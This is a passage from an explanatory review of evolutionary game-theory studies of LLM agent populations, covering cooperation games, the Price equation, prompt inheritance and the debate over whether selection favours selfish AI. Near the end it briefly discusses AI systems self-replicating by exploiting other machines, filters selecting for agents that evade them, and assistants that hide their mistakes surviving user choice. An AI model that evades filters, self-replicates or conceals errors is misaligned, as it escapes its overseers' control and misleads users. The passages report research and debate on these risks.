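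Twelve agents then played in a Moran process. Each agent had an attitude and, for every match, drew a random strategy written with that attitude. The process ended when all twelve had the same attitude.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, as a range from the lowest to the highest combination of model and prompt style. "Noise" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

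| Starting population | Luck alone | Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each attitude | 33 | 4–19 | 2–27 |
| Four of each, with noise | 33 | 15–37 | 14–40 |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other | 67 | 35–66 | 12–65 |
| Eight aggressive, with noise | 67 | 41–63 | 52–77 |

Without noise, aggression always did worse than chance alone would predict, even when it began with a majority. It won more often from a majority mainly because it started with more agents. For example, with GPT-4o and the direct prompt, an aggressive agent earned 2.09 points a round to a cooperative partner's 1.55, but two cooperative agents earned 3 each. In the balanced population, these payoffs give aggressive agents an average of 2.08 and cooperative ones 2.47. With eight aggressive agents, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection initially favors none of them. Aggression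 took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly its share of the starting population.

Noise helped aggressive programs in the balanced population for all 18 combinations in the two studies. An accidental defection can set off retaliation between two cooperative programs, and Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also makes deliberate exploitation harder to recognise. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs played each other, noise reduced their payoffs from nearly 3 to about 2 with two of the three prompt styles. But even with noise and an initial aggressive majority, the aggressive share rose above its starting 67% in only three of Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations, and one of those increases, to 70%, could be due to chance.

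The labels can mislead, however, because self-criticism made Claude Sonnet 4.6's "aggressive" programs much less aggressive. The gap between their cooperation rate and that of the cooperative programs fell from 56 percentage points to 16, and their score against each other rose from 1 point a round to 2.43. With an aggressive majority, aggressive programs took over in 12% of runs with the direct prompt and 59% after self-criticism. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that self-criticism may therefore make aggressive populations more likely, but a takeover by the revised programs would do far less harm.

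The 500 runs also make the results look more precise than they are, because they reuse the same 75 strategies for each combination. They show accurately how selection acts on those strategies, but not how much the result would change if the same language model wrote another 75.

### Hundreds of users and larger groups

The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 public-spirited and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games. The study simulated 512 users, each with one of the three language models and one of the two attitudes. Each user played four games per generation in random groups of either four or 64, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

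In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2. In the collective-risk game, which had no lottery, everyone received 2 units in any round in which at least half the group paid 1 unit. In the common-pool game, players harvested from a stock that regrew, taking either a restrained amount or twice that amount.

After each generation, users could copy the language model and attitude of a randomly chosen peer through payoff-based imitation. Each trait also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Results are averages of the last 100 of 2,000 generations over 100 runs. With selection strength β at 1, the main setting, welfare was lower in larger groups. From groups of four to groups of 64, it fell from 65% to 4% of the possible range in the public goods game, from 57% to 23% in the collective-risk game, and from 91% to 15% in the common-pool game. The table also covers weaker and stronger selection.

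| Game | Players per game | Welfare, β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 | Public-spirited users, β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Common pool | 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 12% |
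| Common pool | 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% | 36% | 19% | 6% |

The 23% score in the collective-risk game means that the groups of 64 failed almost completely, since a group of that size scores 24% if nobody contributes. Doing nothing scores above zero because zero is the worst possible result, in which the group falls one contributor short and every contribution is wasted.

### Does group selection explain the difference?

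Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four partly to group selection. A small group is more likely than a large one to consist entirely of public-spirited assistants by chance, and if such groups do much better than the others, users will copy their members.

But the replicator equation for the one-shot public goods game already includes these lucky groups in its averages, and it still predicts that contributors decline at both group sizes. The same is true of the collective-risk game if players meet at random and play once. A contributor gives up 1 unit and receives 2 only if the contribution is decisive, so contributing raises a player's expected payoff only if that happens more than half the time. The probability is at most 44% in a group of four and at most about 10% in a group of 64.

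The one-shot calculation omits retaliation, which 20 rounds make possible. Suppose some players in the public goods game contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else did so in the round before. The rest never contribute. A conditional contributor loses 1 − *k*/*n* in the first round if its group contains a defector, but gains a great deal if the group doesn't. Over *r* rounds, conditional contributors earn more than defectors on average if their share of the population satisfies

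$$x > \left[\frac{1-k/n}{(k-1)(r-1)}\right]^{1/(n-1)}$$

With *k* = 2 and 20 rounds, the threshold is 30% in groups of four and 95% in groups of 64. Chance grouping matters here only because players change their behaviour depending on their group.

Contributors in the larger groups also get back much less of what they contribute. If the multiplier rose to 32 in the larger group, a contributor would get back half of each unit, as in a group of four, but the threshold would still be 89%. The main obstacle in this example is therefore that one defector among 64 players is enough to end cooperation. More tolerant strategies would keep cooperating despite a defector, but this would let it keep exploiting them.

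Other settings could give different results. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas (2014)* considers people playing one-shot games and concludes that cooperation is less likely in larger groups unless the larger size also raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers its cost. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game (2011)* reports that very large groups promoted cooperation in simulations on a grid. It also cites an experiment in which groups of 40 or 100 people provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10.

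In the common-pool game, group size directly changes the incentive to take the larger harvest. If everyone else always shows restraint, a player in a group of four who always takes the larger harvest earns only about 15% more over 20 rounds than it would by showing restraint, because it depletes its own future supply. In a group of 64, always taking the larger harvest nearly doubles the player's earnings.

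The robustness checks also count against group selection as the main explanation. The results hardly changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky and unlucky groups. Stronger selection also made public-spirited users much rarer in the public goods and common-pool games, whereas it should make them more common if selection favoured them in small groups. Random changes alone would keep their share at about 50%, so selection already disfavoured them at β = 1 in the public goods game, even in groups of four.

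Welfare nevertheless stayed fairly high in small groups because many selfish strategies also cooperated there. Gemini's selfish strategies contributed far more often than the other models' in every round of the public goods game except the last. In the common-pool game with groups of four and β at 4, 87% of users ended up with Gemini and the selfish attitude, yet welfare was 94%, so the share of selfish prompts was a poor predictor of welfare in that case.

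### Why the two-player results look better

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between these results and the cooperative outcomes in populations of twelve, and leaves open whether population size or the selection rule explains it. The number of players per game is a more likely explanation, because changing this number in the 2026 study turned fairly good outcomes into very poor ones while the population and the selection rule stayed the same.

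Retaliation is also much more precise in a two-player game, where defecting in response to a defection hurts only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group, and the players in the 2026 study saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones. In a group of 64, each withheld unit lowers a defector's payoff by only 1/32 of a unit. The two-player matches also lasted 1,000 rounds instead of 20, so being exploited in the first round barely affected a cooperator's total payoff.

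A small population by itself should make cooperation harder. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, for example, selection within a single group favoured the lowest contributor. Chance also has more influence in a smaller population, but it would push aggression towards its starting share, and aggression finished well below that share in balanced populations without noise.

The selection rules also differ, which affects how the results should be interpreted. The Moran process had no mutation and ended with a single attitude, while users in the 2026 study kept changing at random and never settled completely. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running the two-player game with 512 users and imitation, then changing one feature at a time.

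### Live agents among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let language models choose each move during play. The 24 initial players were two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the two-player studies above. The match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the prompt stated this probability. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half, so it could work when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, but not 75%.

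Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its play roughly in line with the theory. It cooperated in 85% of moves when the chance of the match ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of moves under the same three conditions. In the tournament with very short matches, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 over five phases, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third. Cooperation therefore fell both because Gemini cooperated less and because selection removed GPT-4o mini, which had kept cooperating. These are old models, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

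When the chance of ending was 25%, each player kept the same number of copies throughout the tournament with the newer models. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable equilibrium, but rounding in their selection rule could have produced it. The rule multiplies a player's number of copies by the square of its payoff relative to the average, then rounds to a whole number. A player with two copies gains a third only if it earns about 12% more than average, and loses one only if it earns about 13% less. Smaller differences have no effect, however long they last. In a larger population, the same differences might have changed the mix of players considerably.

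### Programs that read each other

Agents can revise the strategies they write. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, over ten rounds, two agents running on the language model Kimi K2 each submitted a program, saw the opponent's code and the results, and rewrote their own. During play, each program could also read the opponent's current code, so it could cooperate on condition that the other program would too, instead of waiting to see what the other did.

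The researchers gave the agents one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. They then applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with only the cooperative goal or only the deceptive goal were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which goal took over. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can gain points by taking coins at the other's expense, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that simple reciprocal programs work well in the prisoner's dilemma, but are harder to write for the Coin Game because it requires spatial planning.

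The agents could read their opponents' code, but this did not guarantee cooperation. Their programs analysed that code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. These results come from one language model and ten runs per pairing, so small differences in the payoffs could change the predicted winner.

### Assumptions in the selection rule

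In all of these simulations, the researchers decide what gets copied, how strongly payoffs affect copying and which alternatives exist. When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to their cooperation mechanisms, for instance, they chose six language models and gave them equal starting shares. The games show how much the strategies earn against each other, and those payoffs and the copying rule then determine the outcome, apart from chance.

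In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 had lower welfare than groups of four in all three games and at all three selection strengths, so the prediction that the larger groups do worse doesn't depend on the exact value of β, the selection strength. The predicted share of public-spirited users in the common-pool game is less informative, because it falls from 61% to 12% in groups of four as β rises from 0.25 to 4, and the researchers did not estimate β from the behaviour of real users.

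Varying β also does not test the more basic assumption that users copy those who earn more. Researchers can at least measure how much of a change in behaviour comes from selection by adding a control in which payoffs do not affect copying, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) does. Such a control is especially useful when language models rewrite the strategies they pass on, because the rewriting itself may push behaviour in one direction.

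## Populations in which prompts are inherited

In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, language models wrote all the strategies before selection began. If agents instead inherit prompts, and a language model rewrites each prompt before it is passed on, new behaviour can appear in every generation. But the rewriting can have a mutation bias, meaning that it pushes a trait in one direction without any selection. For example, if the language model made every instruction slightly more polite, the population would eventually become polite even if politeness gave agents no advantage.

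Language models can be biased in which information they pass on. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which language models passed stories along a chain. Like people, the models favoured negative and social information over other kinds.

### Separating selection from rewriting

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to copying. Let $z_i$ be agent *i*'s trait, such as the share of its money it gives away. Let $w_i$ be the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference between those copies and the original. Then

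$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change in the trait during copying. It is zero if copying is exact, as it is in replicator dynamics.

Suppose four agents donate different amounts, the stingier ones leave more copies, and rewriting makes every copy 20 percentage points more generous than its original.

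| Agent | Donates | Copies left | Each copy donates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 60% |
| C | 60% | 1 | 80% |
| D | 80% | 0 | – |

The average donation rises from 50% to 55%. Selection alone would lower it to 35%, but rewriting adds 20 points. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that selection favors generosity. In a control without selection, where every agent leaves exactly one copy, the average would rise to 70%, which would show that rewriting is biased toward larger donations.

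The equation is true by arithmetic, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies both terms. A persistent bias can greatly change a forecast. In the public goods game, suppose rewriting turns defectors into cooperators at rate *b* and never does the reverse. The replicator equation becomes

$$\dot x = (1-x)\left[\,b - \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)x\right]$$

and cooperation settles at *b*/(1 − *k*/*n*) if that is below 1. With *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, this is 20% in groups of four and about 10% in groups of 64. A forecaster who knew the payoffs but ignored the bias would predict zero in both.

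### Personality descriptions as genes

*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) stayed fairly close to the standard theory. Each of its 30 agents had an English sentence of about ten words describing its personality. A small version of Llama 2 read the sentence and chose an action for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds in a prisoner's dilemma. Those 16 choices became the agent's fixed strategy. Agents then played 20 rounds against every other agent, with a 5% chance that any move would be reversed, and reproduced in proportion to their average payoff. Offspring inherited the parent's sentence, but in 5% of cases Llama 2 rephrased it to sound more cooperative or more selfish, with the direction chosen at random.

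Over 1,000 generations, populations swung between cooperation and defection. Mutation can cause similar swings in standard models of the repeated game. In one run, agents cooperated in about 5% of moves until roughly the 300th generation. The dominant sentence in that period was "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely." Cooperation later reached 75%, then fell to 15% within about 50 generations.

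Cooperation averaged 31% over all 15 runs. In a control experiment, agents inherited the list of 16 actions directly, and mutation flipped one or two of them at random. Cooperation there averaged 50%. The gap could come from how the two kinds of mutation affect behaviour, rather than from stronger selection against cooperation when agents inherit descriptions. Random flips favour neither action, so the control population would average about 50% without any selection. The actions Llama 2 produced from the sentences leaned towards defection. The most selfish of the seven starting sentences produced cooperation about 10% of the time, and the most cooperative only about 70%. A population that drifted evenly between selfish and cooperative sentences might therefore average about 40%. Suzuki and Arita did not run either version without selection, so the averages don't show how strong selection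 was, or whether it favoured cooperation or defection.

It helps that people can read inherited sentences, but the wording can mislead them. The word most closely associated with successfully exploiting a partner was "skepticism", but "caring" and "genuinely" were also in the top five, from sentences such as "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." Someone who screened the population for selfish language could easily have missed agents with sentences like this.

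*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes a related experiment in which 50 GPT-4o agents inherited prompts in English, French or Hindi for 100 generations. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network shape, although its stability depended heavily on the network. Either term of the Price equation, selection or transmission, could produce this persistence.

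### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes asked whether societies of agents could develop cooperation based on reputation without any built-in rule for judging others. Each society had 12 agents running on the same language model, and each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give any part of their holdings to a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors and recipients then switched roles. No two agents met twice. A donor saw what share the recipient had last given away, what the partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The agents did not know when the game would end.

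The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and final scores as advice and were told to modify it into strategies of their own. Recipients in the last round have an advantage because they never have to give anything back, so Vallinder and Hughes had each generation play the game twice, with every agent a last-round recipient once. For each of three language models, they ran five societies for ten generations.

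Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became more cooperative in three of the five runs. Average holdings declined in all five GPT-4o runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash societies improved for a while and then declined sharply. In each model's most successful run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. A sample Claude strategy from the first generation opened by donating 40%, and one from the tenth opened by donating 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% and 6%.

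These patterns did not change when donations were worth 1.5 or 3 times their cost instead of twice. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's improvement became weaker and Gemini's disappeared. In CoopEval, by contrast, agents did worse with the fuller record.

#### The first generation

The two Claude societies that failed gave away 44% and 47% of their holdings on average in the first generation. The three that succeeded gave away 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that societies below some threshold of initial cooperation inevitably end in mutual defection. Evolutionary models of repeated games have a similar threshold. But with five runs, the three successes would have the three highest starting figures one time in ten by chance. The first-generation average also covers all 12 rounds, so it reflects both the agents' initial cooperation and their reactions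 to one another.

Because holdings compound, a graph of final holdings can also show a large gap between two societies whose members give only slightly different shares. If every donor always gave 44%, agents would end with about 240 units on average. At 54%, they would end with about 550, and at 100% with 30,720.

#### Punishment

In another version, donors could spend units to take twice as many from the recipient. Average holdings rose for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and barely changed for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which destroyed much wealth, while Claude agents punished in about one encounter in 1,700. Punishment this rare cannot have directly reduced free riders' payoffs by much. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the five Claude societies with punishment may have started better than the five without it.

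#### Selection or biased rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for Claude's success. Its agents started out more generous, though not much more than Gemini's. They may also have punished free riders well enough that generous agents finished richer and survived. Claude may also have tended to make strategies more generous when it rewrote them.

The last two explanations correspond to the two terms of the Price equation, and there are signs of both. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The two effects could therefore have reinforced each other, raising generosity among Claude agents and lowering it among GPT-4o agents.

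Comparing new agents with survivors is not enough to measure the bias, because a strategy that matches other agents' generosity will donate more in a generous society even if its wording is unchanged. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a rigorous test would have new agents play against a fixed set of partners. Their new agents were also told that only the better-performing half would survive, and could read the survivors' scores. A language model could use this information to work out a better strategy, so the rewriting was not the blind variation that evolutionary models usually assume.

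Some of the changes had nothing to do with payoffs. The sample Claude strategy from the tenth generation called for larger donations in "the final 14% of rounds", but the agent using it could not know which rounds those were. The rule never took effect, so selection could not have favoured it for its results.

All three language models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones, so its figures are of little use for predicting how present-day agents will behave.

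### Selection between societies

The five Claude societies never competed with one another. If they had, people might have copied the strategies of the richest society, and generosity could have spread even if stingy agents did best within each society. The Price equation can also be applied to groups instead of agents. Its first term then measures whether more cooperative groups leave more copies, and its second how the share of cooperators changes within groups.

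Two groups of four play the public goods game with *k* = 2, one with three cooperators and the other with one. Players leave copies in proportion to their payoffs. The first group earns 7 units in total and the second earns 5, so the first leaves more copies, which by itself would raise the overall share of cooperators from 50% to 54%. But defectors earn more than cooperators within each group, and this lowers the share by 12.5 percentage points, to about 42%. If one group contained only cooperators and the other only defectors, neither group's composition would change, and the overall share of cooperators would rise to 67%.

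Selection between groups is therefore most effective when groups differ greatly and stay different. An operator who copies the prompts of an entire successful team would help keep the groups different, but one who copies the highest earner from each team would restore the advantage of defecting.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues included a condition without selection. Their populations each had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

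Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Agents that went bankrupt left the market. Each replacement inherited its prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, but Claude first rewrote the prompt under an instruction to vary it. The neutral condition had no payments, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

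The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory. The language model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rule either. Neither could adapt deliberately, so the markets could affect behaviour only by changing which prompts survived and got copied. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Last round |
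|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Without selection, the first term of the Price equation is zero apart from chance, so a consistent change in the neutral condition would come from rewriting. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 percentage points, half as much as in the market that punished mistakes. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons, but ten runs are too few to rule out a large bias in rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues say that some mutation bias is possible. Claude might well tend to add advice about working carefully when it rewrites a prompt for an arithmetic assistant.

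They therefore compared each market's last round with the neutral condition's last round. In the market that punished mistakes, accuracy was significantly higher. Token use was also higher, but the researchers could not distinguish it from the neutral result, so they do not attribute it to selection. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy and token use were both significantly lower.

Comparison with the neutral population changes the estimated strength of selection in both markets. Where mistakes cost money, accuracy finished 57 points above its starting level but only 27 above the neutral population. Where tokens cost money, it finished 27 points below its starting level and 57 below the neutral population. If the neutral population's 30-point rise reflected a real bias, selection in the second market had to overcome it.

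These differences are only rough estimates of the selection term. The market that punished mistakes replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, against two in the neutral condition, so rewriting had less opportunity to change its prompts. The neutral result may therefore overstate how much rewriting contributed in that market. The bias in rewriting may also depend on the prompt, because a prompt that already requires careful checking leaves less room for improvement. A more exact calculation would compare every parent with its copies on the same problems and weight the differences by the number of copies, as the Price equation does.

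#### Why accuracy collapsed

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent could make a profit only if it used fewer than 100 tokens per round. The average agent at the start used 309 and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that suppressed written reasoning survived longer, including some with the phrases "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The market never penalised correct answers, but most of the surviving agents gave wrong ones because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much worse at multiplying large numbers when it does not write out the steps.

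Biologists call characteristics that change together for this kind of reason correlated traits. If agents' success depends only on the number of tokens *t*, and does so linearly, selection changes average accuracy *a* in proportion:

$$\Delta\bar a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}\,\Delta\bar t$$

Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. Accuracy in the token market fell by about 18 percentage points for every 100 tokens saved.

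If operators keep the agents that are cheapest to run, they could also change how cooperative the agents are, even if they ignore cooperation when choosing. Nobody can tell from the payoffs alone whether cooperation would rise or fall, because that depends on how the language model links cooperation to running cost. An evolutionary model that represents each agent only as a cooperator or a defector would miss such effects.

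The final figure of 10% may also not be stable. At 160 tokens per answer, the agents were still losing an average of 60 units per round, so bankruptcies would have continued. In the other market, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the average agent was well above that.

#### Common descent without uniform behaviour

In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, where an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. These takeovers were not fixation, because every new agent had a rewritten prompt and even close relatives could behave differently.

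The experiment shows that selection can change inherited prompts quickly and can outweigh whatever bias the rewriting has. It does not test a prediction about cooperation, because an agent's earnings did not depend on other agents' answers. It used only one language model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted the population size, number of rounds and rewriting instruction in a pilot.

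### When agents choose what to copy

In all these experiments, the researchers' rules determined whose text the next generation received. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jaques, 2026) instead studied agents that decide for themselves whether, when and from whom to copy. Each agent pursued its own reward and kept skill files of written instructions that it could revise. Searching independently, learning from others and acting all used the same limited token budget.

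In controlled environments, established social-learning algorithms benefited from their peers, but three language models did not. The models earned less per token than agents learning alone because they explored too narrowly or ran out of tokens before acting. When the models could write their own skills, observing others helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another use fewer tokens on private search. Neither did better than independent learners using the same number of tokens. Payoff-based imitation may therefore describe users who can easily compare results better than it describes language models that must use tokens for each comparison.

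Copying also concentrated the population around fewer independent discoveries. This limits later selection, because the first term of the Price equation is zero when every agent has the same text, however large the payoffs are. Any further change must then begin with rewriting, which gives the language model's biases more influence over how the population changes.

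## Agent groups in actual deployment

The experiments with inherited prompts met, by design, the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Deployed agents probably meet all three to some extent, since people use many different prompts and language models, copy them, and copy some more than others. But knowing this is little help in predicting which behaviours will spread, because that also depends on who chooses what to copy, and why.

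### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and that competition could weaken people's safety measures enough for natural selection to dominate AI development. "Selfish" here describes traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, such as helping developers build systems that people find harder to interpret (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*). In a social dilemma, a selfish player harms the other players instead. The spread of greedy assistants on the rate-limited service would fit evolutionary game theory, but those assistants would still be serving their own users.

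Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider it very different from typical natural selection, in which offspring inherit from one or two parents and small, unplanned variations accumulate. AI developers borrow from competitors, replace whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication and argue that even fierce competition need not favour selfish systems if companies, customers and regulators prefer docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

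In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They are less confident that breeding is safe. Farmers mostly selected for traits that didn't make animals harder to control, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which might make AI harder to control. And once a developer publishes a language model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can copy and modify the model, including people who want it to evade filters.

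Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many breeders is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced today's dogs and crops, and a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. That is a good answer if the selectors want different things, but if they all want lower costs, their separate choices will favor the same traits. In the simulated arithmetic market, charging for tokens was enough to make accuracy collapse, although nobody had selected against accuracy.

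The exchange continued in July. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can test complex systems only by observing their behaviour, and that this may miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, but a system that handles a million tasks a day will fail this way about ten times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders always selected animals by visible traits without understanding the genetics. But unlike a breeder's mistake, which initially affects one litter, a developer's mistake affects every copy of the language model.

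Attempts at control can also select for evasion, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the April paper. Suppose a filter removes 99% of ordinary harmful agents but only half of those that can evade it. If one harmful agent in 1,000 can evade the filter at first, evaders make up about 5% of the survivors after one round and 71% after two. For their share to keep growing, the survivors must leave copies that inherit the ability to evade. Withdrawing a language model entirely leaves no survivors, but a provider can't withdraw copies of published weights from other people's computers.

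Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that the ability did not evolve. For the copies to evolve, they would have to differ in ways that later copies inherit and that affect how widely they spread. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

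Boudry's case for domestication assumes that customers' preferences shape which systems survive. If customers keep the assistant that seems most helpful, one that hides its mistakes could outlast one that admits them, even though neither has any interest in surviving. Boudry therefore goes too far when he writes that nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone.

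### What gets copied in practice

Selection could act on deployed agents when users switch products, developers retire versions, or people and agents copy prompts and skill files. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* assumes that operators try different prompts, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. This assumption is plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong the selection is.

Market share figures can't show whether users imitate based on payoffs, because a discount, a default setting or an employer's contract can also move users. A better test would follow individual users over time, recording their set-ups, results and what they know about other people's results. If users imitate based on payoffs, those who learn that someone else is doing better should switch to that person's set-up more often than similar users who don't. Grujić and Lenaerts made this comparison in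 the laboratory by hiding neighbours' earnings from some participants. A company could do something similar by showing performance comparisons to a random half of its customers. The result would also provide an estimate of β.

Retiring or updating a language model differs from imitation because no user copies another. In the earlier example of 100 assistants, restraint fell from 50% to 30% after half the cautious users switched to greedy prompts. Payoff-based imitation with β = 1 would need nearly nine comparisons per user to produce this shift, if the greedy users' lead matched the average lead of a constant defector in small groups in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. A provider whose language model ran all the cautious assistants could cause the same fall in a day with an update that lowered their restraint from 90% to 50%. In the Price equation, the update would count as a change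 in transmission, and the selection term would be zero.

Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime, so an agent tied to that version should stay the same until its operator switches it to another model or Anthropic retires that version. An evolutionary model could work reasonably well between such changes, but it can't predict when they will happen or how the next version will play.

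The number of independent lineages matters too. Suppose each language model's rate of restraint varies by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average across 10,000 equally common, independent lineages would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. With three lineages, it would be 11.5 points, however many agents ran on them. The overall level of restraint would then depend heavily on accidents in the training of three products. Different prompts add variation, but they don't make the agents independent if the language model shapes how they respond to any prompt. Modified copies of open-weight models are closer to separate lineages, though many share a recent ancestor.

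### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum like Reddit that opened in January 2026, provides a public record of agents interacting outside an experiment. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there. Many run on OpenClaw, a framework that prompts an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether these agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks and checked whether each block moved towards the most popular posts in the previous block and away from the least popular. On average it did not, and the results were almost the same when the votes were shuffled at random. Agents' later posts also grew no more similar to posts they had commented on. The most influential agents changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

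*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 148,000 agents over the forum's first month and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards. Popular agents published more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the first measured what agents wrote and *MoltNet* measured how much they wrote. But the *MoltNet* result may not show a response to votes. Older posts have had more time to collect upvotes, so an agent's most upvoted post may tend to come early even if the agent ignores votes.

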